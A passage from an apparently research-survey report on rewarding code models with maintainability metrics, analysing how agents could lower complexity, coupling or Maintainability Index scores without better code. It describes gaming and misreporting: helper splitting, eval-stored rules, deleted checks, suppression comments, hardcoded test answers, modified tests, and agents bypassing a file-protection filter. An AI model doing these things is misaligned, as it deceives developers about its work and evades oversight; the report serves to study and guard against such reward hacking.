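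The measure of maintainability was also narrow. It came from MyPy, a type checker that reports missing annotations and operations on incompatible types. In one example, MyPy catches a temperature conversion function that declares the temperature as text and then tries to subtract a number from it. Annotations can also help a reader understand what a function expects, but a function with 50 nested branches can still pass a type checker. The result therefore supports rewarding consistent types alongside tests, but provides almost no evidence about whether rewarding low complexity would help.

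A reward based only on static analysis does not always cause a collapse. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which draft a whole program and refine it repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. One reward they tried was the score from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, poor style and signs of complexity. They gave this reward only to code that followed Python's grammar, and ran no tests during training.

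For the model DiffuCoder, this worked better than rewarding passed tests. The table shows the percentage of problems for which all three sampled solutions passed.

| Reward used to train DiffuCoder | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Any code that can be extracted from the answer | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |

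Most of the large gain on HumanEval came from rewarding the model for producing any extractable code at all, and Pylint added only 1.9 points. The training problems were also so hard for the model that it almost never passed the tests, which gave it hardly any signal to learn from. Pylint can still provide some, for example by detecting an undefined variable. A capable coding agent, by contrast, passes the tests on many tasks and needs a way to distinguish between working solutions.

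The results for a second model, Dream-Coder, were mixed. It scored 70.9 on HumanEval with the Pylint reward, compared with 69.1 with the test reward, but its MBPP scores with the two rewards were almost the same. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 4.0 with the Pylint reward, about half its score with the reward for extractable code.

Neither study explains why one model collapsed and the others did not. One possible reason is that training can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes, so a model that never submits an empty program during training is never rewarded for one. If so, a short run without a collapse is weak evidence that a longer run would avoid one. Requiring code that follows the grammar is not enough to prevent a collapse, because a trivial program follows it too. Ouyang and colleagues measured success by tests, so their experiments also do not show whether the Pylint reward made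 the code easier to change.

### Assigning blame to particular tokens

Most of these rewards give a whole program a single number, which doesn't show which part of the code raised or lowered it. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) instead traces each finding from Ruff, another Python analyzer, to the tokens responsible. An unused import, for instance, lowers the reward for its own tokens. When a signal has no clear location, such as a failed test, the method spreads it evenly over the code.

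Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with a reward that combined static quality scoring with tests, a grammar check and a comparison with the data flow of a reference solution. The share of MBPP problems it solved rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. The baseline was the model before any of this training, so the gain could have come entirely from the tests. The researchers call for experiments that remove one component at a time, and for ways to reduce the influence of code length on the reward.

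The method would suit some structural metrics better than others. A tool could trace cyclomatic complexity to individual `if` and `while` keywords, but the model would learn to avoid those keywords even where the program needs the decision. Coupling is harder to trace this way because it also depends on code in other classes.

### Training compared with choosing the best of four

None of the experiments so far tested whether a developer could get the same improvement without training. Kadam tested this in October 2026. In the main comparison, every method could make the same number of model calls per task, usually four. The baseline, best-of-n sampling, used its calls to generate separate solutions, discarded those that failed the example tests in the prompt, and kept the one with the fewest analyzer findings, weighted by importance. Any more elaborate method has to beat this baseline to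 justify the extra effort.

Kadam trained two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with GRPO. The reward required code to pass the tests and have no findings from Pylint, Bandit (a security analyzer) or Safety (a tool that checks for vulnerable packages). The trained models then wrote four solutions per task, and Kadam picked one, both as for the baseline, so any difference from the baseline is an effect of training. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error for that difference.

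| Measure | Model | One solution, untrained | Best of four, untrained | Best of four, trained | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | 31B | 26.52 | 19.23 | 12.93 | ±2.17 |
| | 26B | 28.89 | 20.65 | 13.96 | ±2.10 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 31B | 9.83 | 8.86 | 8.39 | ±0.92 |
| | 26B | 9.69 | 9.91 | 9.37 | ±0.68 |
| Model judge's rating of maintainability (1 to 5) | 31B | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 | ±0.11 |
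| | 26B | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 | ±0.06 |
| HumanEval+ problems solved (%) | 31B | 96.06 | 94.01 | 88.34 | ±3.16 |
| | 26B | 89.16 | 86.38 | 92.85 | ±4.08 |
| New contest problems solved (%) | 31B | 27.68 | 29.13 | 28.11 | ±6.26 |
| | 26B | 22.99 | 24.11 | 22.75 | ±5.66 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the findings by 6.30 per 1,000 lines for the larger model and 6.69 for the smaller one, about a third in both cases. It reduced them more than the study's two other training methods, which imitated clean solutions or learned from pairs of cleaner and less clean ones. But SonarQube, which counted the findings, imports reports from the analyzers that supplied the reward, so the reduction mainly shows that the models learned to do what was rewarded.

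The measures outside the reward hardly changed. Cognitive complexity fell slightly in both models' code, but by less than the margin of error. Scores from the judge, a separate language model, rose by 0.17 points for the smaller model's code and showed no clear change for the larger model's. Scores from a second judge, from another company, also improved for only one of the two models. Human ratings rose by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

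Training cut the number of maintainability findings by a third, but the author's ratings of the code barely changed. This illustrates the difference between an association and a causal effect, because the ratings had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the number of findings across 440 programs from various models and methods.

The judge's ratings for the 31B model follow a similar pattern. Choosing the best of four solutions removed 7.29 findings per 1,000 lines and raised the rating by 0.74. Training then removed another 6.30 findings per 1,000 lines but raised the rating by only 0.03. Some of the first increase probably came from discarding solutions that failed the example tests, and a rating of 4.48 leaves little room on a scale that ends at 5. Still, the results fit the earlier argument that a metric's association with quality can weaken as optimization continues.

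Kadam also tested a method that pushes even harder to reduce analyzer findings, without any training. It shows the model the analyzer's findings on its code, asks it to fix them, and repeats this several times. With the 31B model, this left 10.19 findings per 1,000 lines, the fewest of any method in the experiment, including reinforcement learning. But the judge's rating was among the lowest, 0.54 points below that of best-of-n sampling.

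The effect on correctness is hard to interpret. On HumanEval+, training lowered the larger model's score by 5.67 points compared with best-of-n and raised the smaller one's by 6.47. Neither change appeared on programming contests held after the models' training data ended, although the margins of error there are wide enough that a loss of several points could go undetected. HumanEval+ is old enough that the models have probably seen its problems, so its scores may reflect memory more than skill. A reward that combined tests with findings at least avoided the collapse that Yao and colleagues saw.

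The study has several limitations. Kadam is the sole author, and the other human raters were colleagues at the same company. If the sample was spread evenly over the methods, only about 20 of the rated programs came from the models trained by reinforcement learning, so the ratings could easily miss a modest improvement. The quality measures include programs that fail their tests, so a model could look better by writing short, broken code. Because the quality tasks mostly ask for single Python functions, they can't show whether training changes how an agent divides a large program into classes, which is where coupling and inheritance would matter.

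### Why people noticed an improvement in only one study

The two studies made different comparisons, so their human results can both hold even though they seem to conflict. Robeyns and Aitchison compared single solutions from two models, one trained with a quality reward and the other without. Kadam compared the best of four solutions before and after training, using a ranker that already favored code with few findings. Training can improve a model's typical solution and still add little once a tool has picked the best of several. If so, the reward mainly saves money, because a developer pays for training once instead of paying for extra solutions to every task.

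The apparent gain from training in Kadam's results depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The judge scored the best of four solutions from the trained model 0.77 points higher than a single solution from the untrained 31B model, but best-of-n sampling alone accounts for 0.74 of those points.

The studies also asked for human opinions in different ways. A forced choice between two programs can reveal a small but consistent difference. If two programs are alike except that one has type annotations and no unused imports, most raters will choose that one, even if they would give both the same score out of five. The 78.6% figure therefore measures how often people preferred the code, not how much better they thought it was.

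Model size may explain some of the rest. The people in the 2025 experiment saw code from a model with 3 billion parameters, whose programs often contained obvious clutter. Stronger models leave less to clean up. In Kadam's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 21.37 maintainability findings per 1,000 lines in a single attempt, compared with 29.22 for the weaker open model gpt-oss-120b.

Kadam's study is more relevant to a developer deciding how to train a capable agent today, because it used larger models, reported margins of error and measured several outcomes that were not in the reward. It gives little reason to expect much from an analyzer reward beyond cleaner analyzer reports. The earlier study suggests a real benefit is still possible, especially for small models that answer in one attempt. In both studies, people judged finished code by reading it rather than changing it, so neither measured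 maintainability directly.

MaintainCoder, an experiment cited in Kadam's review, changed the requirements after the code was written. Some systems that scored well on the Maintainability Index produced code that became less correct after the change. The Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity also gave conflicting results, even though the index's formula includes cyclomatic complexity. Rewarding either metric would have worsened the code's score on the other.

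### Lower complexity without a complexity reward

Training can also lower complexity without any reward for doing so. In *CoRe-Code*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a planner model to outline an algorithm and a coder model to turn the outline into a program. The planner's reward depends on how many tests the resulting programs pass and how quickly their estimated running time grows with input size. The coder's reward depends on tests and memory use, but a program earns the memory part only if it passes every test.

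Dou and colleagues measured maintainability by average cyclomatic complexity, and report an improvement over the original models and competing methods. Neither reward included complexity. The reward for faster algorithms may have lowered it indirectly, since replacing a nested loop with a single pass removes a decision and saves time. A clearer plan may also have led to fewer special cases. Either would be a better reason for complexity to fall than a direct penalty, because the model would have to find a simpler solution. But complexity could also have fallen because the programs were shorter and handled fewer cases, and we can't tell from the metric which explanation is right.

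The study may also offer some evidence on whether Robeyns and Aitchison's reward harms correctness in larger models. Dou and colleagues state that they adopted it for reinforcement learning, apparently to train the methods they compared with their own. If their GRPO baseline used the reward unchanged, the reward did not obviously harm correctness, because that baseline solved more problems than the original model on all four benchmarks, for each of three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, went from 67.7% to 73.4% on MBPP. A version rewarded only for passing tests might have improved more, so this comparison cannot show how much, if at all, the quality part of the reward reduced correctness.

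More capable models also write cleaner code by default. Across the 13 models Kadam tested, the share of new contest problems a model solved correlated at −0.96 with its maintainability findings per 1,000 lines. This does not show that better problem-solving causes cleaner code, because the models' developers may already use private quality rewards, or the same training data may improve both skills. It is still another reason to compare copies of a model trained with and without a structural reward, since the code might have become cleaner anyway as the model became more capable.

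## How an agent could lower each metric without improving the code

No published experiment appears to have rewarded low complexity or low coupling on its own, so what follows is analysis. An edit counts as *observed* if a study found models making it, even if nothing rewarded them for it, and as *predicted* if it is inferred only from how tools compute the metric. Good programmers make many of the same edits for good reasons, so a developer can't simply forbid them.

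The example is a function that prices an order. It checks the input, applies discounts for quantity and customer type, subtracts a coupon and adds sales tax.

```python
def price(unit, qty, customer, coupon, country):
    if unit < 0 or qty < 1:
        raise ValueError("invalid order")
    total = unit * qty
    if qty >= 100:
        total *= 0.90
    elif qty >= 20:
        total *= 0.95
    if customer == "staff":
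        total *= 0.70
    elif customer == "member":
        total *= 0.95
    if coupon == "TEN" and total >= 50:
        total -= 10
    if country == "DE":
        total *= 1.19
    elif country == "FR":
        total *= 1.20
    elif country == "IE":
        total *= 1.23
    return round(total, 2)
```

Radon, a Python analysis tool, starts a function's cyclomatic complexity at one and adds one for each `if`, `elif`, `and` and `or` (*Introduction to Code Metrics*, Radon documentation). The function has eleven of these, so its complexity is 12, above McCabe's limit of 10.

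### Splitting the function

An agent can move each group of decisions into its own function. In this version, the new functions communicate through a shared dictionary:

```python
order = {}

def check():
    if order["unit"] < 0 or order["qty"] < 1:
        raise ValueError("invalid order")

def volume_discount():
    if order["qty"] >= 100:
        order["total"] *= 0.90
    elif order["qty"] >= 20:
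        order["total"] *= 0.95

# customer_discount, coupon_discount and tax follow the same pattern

def price(unit, qty, customer, coupon, country):
    order.update(unit=unit, qty=qty, customer=customer,
                 coupon=coupon, country=country, total=unit * qty)
    check()
    volume_discount()
    customer_discount()
    coupon_discount()
    tax()
    return round(order["total"], 2)
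```

`tax` has a complexity of 4, the other four helpers have 3 each, and `price` has 1. The maximum has fallen from 12 to 4, but the total has risen from 12 to 17 because each of the five new functions adds 1. The code still makes the same eleven decisions.

It is also harder to change safely. The coupon applies only to totals of at least 50, so the result of `coupon_discount` depends on which functions ran before it, and nothing in its definition shows this. An order of 20 items at 2.60 each should come to 49.40 before tax, too little for the coupon. If a programmer moves the `coupon_discount` call before the volume discount, the coupon applies and the same order comes to 39.90. Two orders processed at the same time could also overwrite each other's data.

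A better split would pass values as arguments and return the results, as in `total = volume_discount(total, qty)`. Each line of `price` would then show what that step needs, and a programmer could test `tax` on its own. This version has the same complexity scores as the one with the shared dictionary.

Splitting code into smaller methods or classes is often worthwhile. *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) summarizes a review of 76 studies in which extracting methods or classes cut cyclomatic complexity by up to 30% and improved cohesion by about 15%, though some studies reported 10% to 15% more coupling. But a 2018 blog post, archived with *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), likens splitting a function for a lower score to accounting fraud, because the program still has the same number of routes through it.

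Agents have split functions when asked to lower complexity. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave coding agents a report after each turn that changed code. The report listed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and included an instruction to bring it under the limit. A control group received the same general advice about writing maintainable code but no measurements. The study involved no training.

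Their main outcome was *erosion*, adapted from the benchmark *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which noted that agents tend to patch new logic into functions that are already complex. Each function gets a weight equal to its complexity times the square root of its lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. The original pricing function, taken alone, has an erosion of 1, and both split versions have an erosion of 0.

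The table shows how the reports changed erosion compared with the control group. In Commit0, agents rebuild Python libraries, and in SlopCodeBench, they keep extending their own programs. For the middle column, Chapados and colleagues recalculated the difference as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller.

| Benchmark and model | Change in erosion | Change after undoing splits | Change in total branches |
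| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% |
| Commit0, GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% |
| Commit0, Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% |
| Commit0, GPT-6 Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% |
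| SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% |

In seven of the eight rows, 9% to 28% of the improvement remains after the splits are undone. The exception is Haiku on SlopCodeBench, which had little erosion to remove. So most of the improvement seems to have come from splitting, although several agents also removed a fair number of decisions.

Most of the splits were probably sensible. When Chapados and colleagues read 20 of the largest reductions, they judged that 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts. The recalculation undoes good and bad helpers alike, so it doesn't measure whether a split was sensible. Complexity reports alone had no detectable effect on hidden tests, with pooled differences of +1.0 percentage points on Commit0 (95% interval −2.0 to +4.0) and +0.3 on SlopCodeBench (−1.2 to +1.8).

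But these agents had also received written instructions that recommended clearly named helpers with explicit inputs and outputs, and warned against meaningless wrappers and deleting required behavior. An agent trained only on a numerical reward would not have these instructions, and it is unknown whether it would split code as sensibly.

### Moving decisions into tables, classes or text

Two small tables can replace five of the eleven decisions:

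```python
CUSTOMER = {"staff": 0.70, "member": 0.95}
TAX = {"DE": 1.19, "FR": 1.20, "IE": 1.23}

# inside price, replacing the customer and country branches:
total *= CUSTOMER.get(customer, 1)   # before the coupon
total *= TAX.get(country, 1)         # after the coupon
```

This lowers the function's complexity from 12 to 7 and improves the code. Adding Spain now takes one table entry, and someone who knows the tax rates could check the table without knowing the code.

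The same idea taken further makes the code worse. Python's `eval` runs a piece of text as code, so an agent could store the conditions themselves as text:

```python
RULES = [
    ("qty >= 100", "total * 0.90"),
    ("20 <= qty < 100", "total * 0.95"),
    ("customer == 'staff'", "total * 0.70"),
    # five more rules in the same form
]

def price(unit, qty, customer, coupon, country):
    if unit < 0 or qty < 1:
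        raise ValueError("invalid order")
    total = unit * qty
    for condition, result in RULES:
        if eval(condition):
            total = eval(result)
    return round(total, 2)
```

The complexity is now 5, lower than with the sensible tables, because the tool doesn't count decisions inside text. Editors and type checkers usually don't check that text either. If a programmer renames `qty` to `quantity`, an automatic renaming tool will probably miss the rules, and the program will fail when a customer places an order. This edit is predicted, as is a smaller one that replaces the volume discount with arithmetic:

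`total *= 1 - 0.10 * (qty >= 100) - 0.05 * (20 <= qty < 100)`

Python treats true as 1 and false as 0, so this line does the work of two branches and adds nothing to the score.

In an object-oriented program, the agent could instead create a class for each type of customer, each with a method that returns its discount. `price` would call that method without checking the type, which lowers its complexity to 10. The three methods each have a complexity of 1, so the total rises to 13. If u functions had each checked the customer type, the total would change by 3 − 2u. The classes therefore lower the total when two or more functions use them, which is also roughly when a programmer would want them.

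### Deleting decisions

Deleting the input check removes two decisions and lowers the function's complexity to 10, McCabe's limit. Maximum, mean and total complexity all fall, and erosion drops from 1 to 0. The function then prices an order for −5 items at 10 each as −50, which a shop might pay out as a refund. Deleting a check improves the code only if another part of the program already guarantees valid input.

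Researchers have observed models omitting logic, though not in response to a complexity reward. Improta and colleagues attributed the short functions in their study partly to missing input checks. *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested how well models break up existing functions. Before refactoring, the most complex function in each sample had an average complexity of 4.60. Llama 3.2 lowered this average the most, to 2.87, but much of its code was incomplete or failed its tests, possibly because it had left out logic. Qwen2.5-Coder lowered it to 3.29, and its code passed the most tests. A reward for low complexity alone would have favored Llama's code.

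A model can also accidentally change what code does when splitting it. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) describes a refactoring that moved an assignment into a new function but lost an index, so the code wrote to a different place. An agent rewarded for splitting would have more opportunities to make this kind of mistake.

### Changing only what the tool counts

Some edits exploit a particular tool's rules. ESLint, which checks JavaScript, offers a "modified" version of cyclomatic complexity that adds one for each `switch` statement, however many cases it has. If the pricing function were in JavaScript, rewriting the three country branches as a `switch` would lower its modified complexity from 12 to 10, but its complexity under the default rules would stay at 12. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) uses a complexity score that adds one for each function and each branch but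 doesn't count Python's lambdas, which are short unnamed functions, as functions, so writing a simple helper as a lambda would lower the score by one.

An agent can also switch off a warning. SonarQube ignores all warnings on a line of Java that contains the comment `NOSONAR`. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent whose designers told it to insert these comments only for false alarms. An agent rewarded for a clean report would presumably learn to use them for real problems too. This would be one of the easier edits to prevent, since a developer could ignore suppression comments when calculating the reward.

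### Coupling

Suppose the shop's program has a `Pricing` class that takes its data from four other classes: `Item`, `Customer`, `Coupon` and `TaxTable`. A fifth class, `Checkout`, calls `Pricing`, so `Pricing` has a CBO of 5. If `Pricing` has one method of its own and calls one method on each of the four data classes, its RFC is also 5.

An agent could have `Checkout` collect all the data in a dictionary and pass that to `Pricing` instead. `Pricing` would then read `data["customer_type"]` instead of calling a method of `Customer`. Its CBO and RFC would both fall to 1, the CBO because only the link to `Checkout` would remain. `Checkout` would need no new links if it already handled all four kinds of object.

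`Pricing` still depends on the same information, but a programmer can no longer find this dependence by searching for uses of `Customer`. If someone renames the dictionary key in `Checkout`, the program fails only when it runs. A registry, an object that returns other objects by name, has a similar effect. A tool that reads `services.get("tax").rate(country)` often can't determine the class of the returned object, so it may not count the dependence.

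Reducing a class's dependence on other classes can also be good design. The original `price` function takes five named values and doesn't depend on any of the four data classes. Its parameters show exactly what it uses, and a programmer can test it without creating a customer object. A class built around that function would have the same CBO as one that accepts an unexplained dictionary.

Merging classes lowers CBO even more directly. If the agent puts `Pricing`, `Item`, `Customer`, `Coupon` and `TaxTable` into one class, every link between them becomes internal and is no longer counted. The reverse happened at Adyen, where a search for higher cohesion broke modules into tiny pieces. Merging makes sense for classes that always change together, but customers and tax rates usually change for different reasons.

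These coupling edits are all predictions, since none of the studies described here rewarded agents for low CBO. Agents may need little incentive to merge code, however, because Chapados and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents already favored large programs in a single file.

Other results suggest that a structural score can improve without other measures improving. *REFINE* (2026) used several cooperating language models to remove code smells, patterns that often indicate poor design. The number of smells fell with all three model configurations, but maintainability, testability, cohesion and code size did not improve consistently.

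### Inheritance depth

Now suppose the shop adds a `TradePricing` class for business customers. It inherits from `Pricing` and changes only the volume discount, so it has a DIT of 1. An agent can lower its DIT to 0 in two ways.

An agent can copy the inherited code into `TradePricing`, as in the earlier `Savings` example. If that includes the whole pricing function, the program gains about 20 lines and another 11 decisions, and someone has to make every tax change twice. Copying is reasonable if the two kinds of pricing are about to diverge so much that sharing code would get in the way.

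Alternatively, `TradePricing` can hold a `Pricing` object and pass calls on to it. Many programmers prefer this to inheritance because the new class can expose only the methods it needs. But if callers expect all ten of `Pricing`'s methods and `TradePricing` changes one, it needs nine more that only forward calls, which adds nine to total complexity. Under the 1991 definition of CBO, which ignores links between parent and child classes, the wrapper also raises coupling by one. Under the 1994 definition, coupling may stay the same, because `TradePricing` may already have used its parent's methods as a subclass.

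Both edits are predictions. A low-DIT reward would favor them equally over inheritance, even though copying is usually much worse for maintenance than forwarding.

### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index is easier to manipulate than the other metrics because some versions award points for comments. Oman and Hagemeister developed it in the early 1990s. According to van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, they asked engineers at Hewlett-Packard to rate the maintainability of several small systems in C and Pascal, then looked for the combination of metrics that best fitted the ratings. The version with comments adds one term to the formula that Chowdhury and colleagues used:

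50 × sin(√(2.4 × C)),

where C is the share of lines that are comments. Some tools use 2.46 instead of 2.4.

The tools express C differently. Micro Focus divides comment lines by source lines, so 30% becomes 0.3. Big-code-analysis uses the percentage, 30, and its developers consider the fraction a bug. Radon and kimun treat the percentage as an angle in degrees and convert it to radians, which gives 0.52. The table shows how many points the comment term adds under each reading.

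| Share of comments | Fraction | Percentage | Percentage converted to radians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +23.5 | −49.1 | +30.1 |
| 20% | +31.9 | +30.1 | +39.6 |
| 30% | +37.5 | +40.4 | +45.0 |
| 50% | +44.5 | −50.0 | +49.6 |

The pricing function has 21 lines of code, so adding nine comment lines would make it 30% comments and raise its maintainability index by between 37 and 45 points. Each decision lowers the index by 0.23 points through the complexity term, so removing all eleven would add only about 2.5. The nine comments could all be `# calculate price` and raise the index as much as an explanation of why the coupon comes before tax. An agent trained to raise the index is therefore predicted to add filler comments, which are about the easiest edit available.

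The percentage reading produces stranger incentives because the sine rises and falls as comments increase. The term reaches its maximum of 50 points when about 1% of lines are comments, falls to nearly −50 at 10%, and returns to 50 at about 26%. An agent trained on this version could learn to keep comments at roughly a quarter of all lines, and raising them to half would lower the score by almost 100 points. It is hard to see how these swings could reflect maintainability.

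*Software Maintainability Index* reports that the comment part of the formula was changed after studies found the index too sensitive to comments. Visual Studio leaves the comment term out, so an agent can't raise the score by adding comments, but the remaining formula mostly measures length. *Halstead/McCabe* replaces Halstead volume and cyclomatic complexity with estimates based only on lines of code. For 99.7% of about 730,000 Java methods, the estimated index is within 10% of the real one. By its formula, a method of 21 lines scores about 86 and one of 5 lines about 119. Splitting the pricing function into six pieces averaging about five lines each would therefore raise the average index by about 30 points, whether or not the pieces share a dictionary.

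At least one training reward already uses the version of the index that includes comments. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write tests and used the index to estimate how difficult the code under test was. Passing tests for code with a low index earned a larger reward. The model wrote only the tests, so it could not manipulate the index by adding comments to the code. The same formula would be much riskier as a reward for the model that writes the code.

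### How the scores are combined

An agent changes many functions at once, so a developer has to combine their scores into one number. The table applies several ways to do this to the versions of the pricing code. The version in the last row keeps the original function unchanged and adds 20 nine-line functions that contain no decisions.

| Version | Maximum | Mean | Total | Erosion | Change in total |
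| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Five helpers, with or without shared state | 4 | 2.8 | 17 | 0 | +5 |
| Classes for customer types | 10 | 3.3 | 13 | 0 | +1 |
| Two lookup tables | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | −5 |
| Rules stored as text | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −7 |
| Input check deleted | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 20 trivial functions added | 12 | 1.5 | 32 | 0.48 | +20 |

Rewarding a low maximum score encourages the agent to split the highest-scoring function and ignore the rest. In a program with a hundred functions that each score 12, simplifying 99 of them would earn no reward.

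An agent can lower the mean complexity per function by adding trivial functions, even if nothing calls them. Van Deursen makes a related criticism of the Maintainability Index, which averages its components. Most code is simple and a few parts are extremely complex, so an average tends to hide the parts that cause the most trouble.

A total has the opposite problem, since the agent could lower it by five points by putting five good helpers back into one function. It also penalizes new features. Supporting a fourth country in the original code adds a decision, and the agent could avoid the penalty by leaving that country out.

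Because erosion is a share above a threshold, an agent has no reason to improve a function further once its complexity falls to 10. Deleting two checks therefore lowers erosion as much as a careful redesign. An agent can also dilute the share by adding trivial functions, which in the last row halves erosion without changing the complicated function.

When an agent works on an existing project, most of the code was there before, so developers may prefer to reward the change in complexity from the previous version. Chapados and colleagues measured erosion this way on SWE-EVO, a benchmark in which agents update published projects. But if the penalty for increases is smaller than the reward for decreases, an agent can add unnecessary decision points in one step and earn reward by removing them in the next.

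Combining measures would block some of these edits. For example, rewarding both a low maximum and a low total would discourage splitting that removes no decisions, but it would discourage the good split as much as the bad one. The version that stores the rules as text would still score very well, because it has the lowest total in the table and only the helpers have a lower maximum. Many programmers would nevertheless consider it the worst version to maintain.

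### Which edits survive a requirement to pass tests

A developer could give the structural reward only to code that passes its tests. This would rule out the empty programs that models wrote when quality was the only reward, but most of the edits above preserve behavior, so the edited code would pass even a perfect test suite. For each edit, the table lists an independent measure that could expose it.

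| Edit | Status | Can thorough tests catch it? | Measure that could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting into helpers with shared state | Splitting observed, shared state predicted | Usually not | Total complexity, and the number of functions that write to data outside themselves |
| Storing rules as text | Predicted | No | Cost of a later change |
| Deleting input checks | Omission observed without a complexity reward | Yes, with invalid inputs | Hidden tests that use invalid inputs |
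| Suppressing warnings | Observed on instruction | No | A second scan that ignores suppression comments |
| Passing a shared dictionary | Predicted | No | Data-flow dependence: which data each class reads, and where it comes from |
| Merging classes | Predicted | No | Class size and cohesion |
| Copying parent methods | Predicted | No | Duplication |
| Wrapping the parent | Predicted | No | CBO and the number of forwarding methods |
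| Adding filler comments | Predicted | No | The index without its comment term |

Total complexity can be used to detect that an agent has split a function, but not to judge whether it did so well. The number of functions that write to outside data is more useful for judging the split. Five of the six functions do this in the version with the shared dictionary, and none do in the version that passes values in and out.

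The amount of work a later change requires is the most general of these measures, but it depends on the change. The version with rules stored as text would do well if the next task were to add Spain, which takes only one new line, but much worse if the task were to rename `qty`. A fair test would need several different changes, chosen without knowledge of how the agent structured the code.

All of this assumes that passing the tests means the code works. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that passing the tests doesn't show that the agent arrived at its patch legitimately. The agent may have changed the tests, found the original solution, or fitted its code to the tests it could read.

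Researchers have repeatedly observed such behavior. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents difficult programming problems in a folder that contained the tests. On the 145 problems with unambiguous requirements, Codex wrote answers to specific tests into its code 0.7% of the time and Claude Code 2.1% of the time. Gemini CLI never did this, but it modified a test file in 0.7% of cases. In 20.7% of cases, Claude Code also wrote what the researchers called heuristic solutions, such as printing 0 for every large input because that was usually the right answer. Three of these solutions also passed the hidden tests.

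Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer tasks with available shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but was trained more by imitating examples, had a rate of 0.6%. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Restricting what the agents could read and change reduced exploits by 87.7% without lowering the success rate.

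The models in these two studies are old, but newer ones still look for shortcuts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks from large open-source projects. Nearly all of them, though not Claude Opus 4.8, searched for an existing answer on at least some tasks, even though the researcher had removed the answers from the environment. In the experiments by Chapados and colleagues, agents working on Commit0 routinely bypassed a filter meant to keep them away from protected files. The researchers excluded 36 runs in which agents had reached hidden material or finished library code. On the other two benchmarks, stronger isolation blocked every attempt.

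A complexity reward could make one form of cheating more attractive. In *SpecBench*, an agent that was supposed to build a compiler produced a 2,900-line table that matched the test inputs to their expected outputs. The same trick works for the pricing function:

```python
ANSWERS = {
    (2.60, 20, "guest", "TEN", "DE"): 58.79,
    # one entry for each visible test
}

def price(*order):
    return ANSWERS[order]
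```

A function that only looks up memorized answers to the visible tests passes all of them and has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, the lowest possible. If the reward counts passing tests and low complexity, this function scores higher than any version that computes the answers. It would fail hidden tests that use different orders, but a partly memorized solution that handles the common orders correctly could still pass them with lower complexity than a full implementation.

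## Other ways to reward maintainable code, and safer uses of the metrics

Most of the edits in the last section would pass the tests, but many would make the code harder to change later. A more direct way to reward maintainability would be to have someone make a later change and measure how well it goes. Three benchmarks do this with models as the maintainers. They were designed to evaluate models, so the points below about their cost and weaknesses as rewards are this report's own analysis.

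### Agents that extend their own programs

In *SlopCodeBench*, an agent writes a program and then extends it as new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, and by the fifth checkpoint also requires Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designed its first version around Python has to rewrite much of it. The specifications describe only the program's outward behavior, the tests stay hidden, and the agent starts each checkpoint with its old code but no memory of the earlier conversation.

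None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% without counting tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. Newer models have since replaced all 15, so these rates are out of date. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem.

The benchmark also scores code structure by measuring erosion and verbosity. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human repositories. It also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' runs, but each of their steps added a whole new feature, while a step for a repository was the gap between two sampled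 commits. A new feature can double the size of a small program, whereas most commits probably change little of a mature one.

Erosion is calculated using cyclomatic complexity, so a rise in erosion is not independent evidence that agents' code is getting worse. Results at the next checkpoint are independent evidence, and the table shows how several measures of the current code correlated with that checkpoint's pass rate and cost.

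| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Mean cyclomatic complexity | −0.05 | 0.22 |
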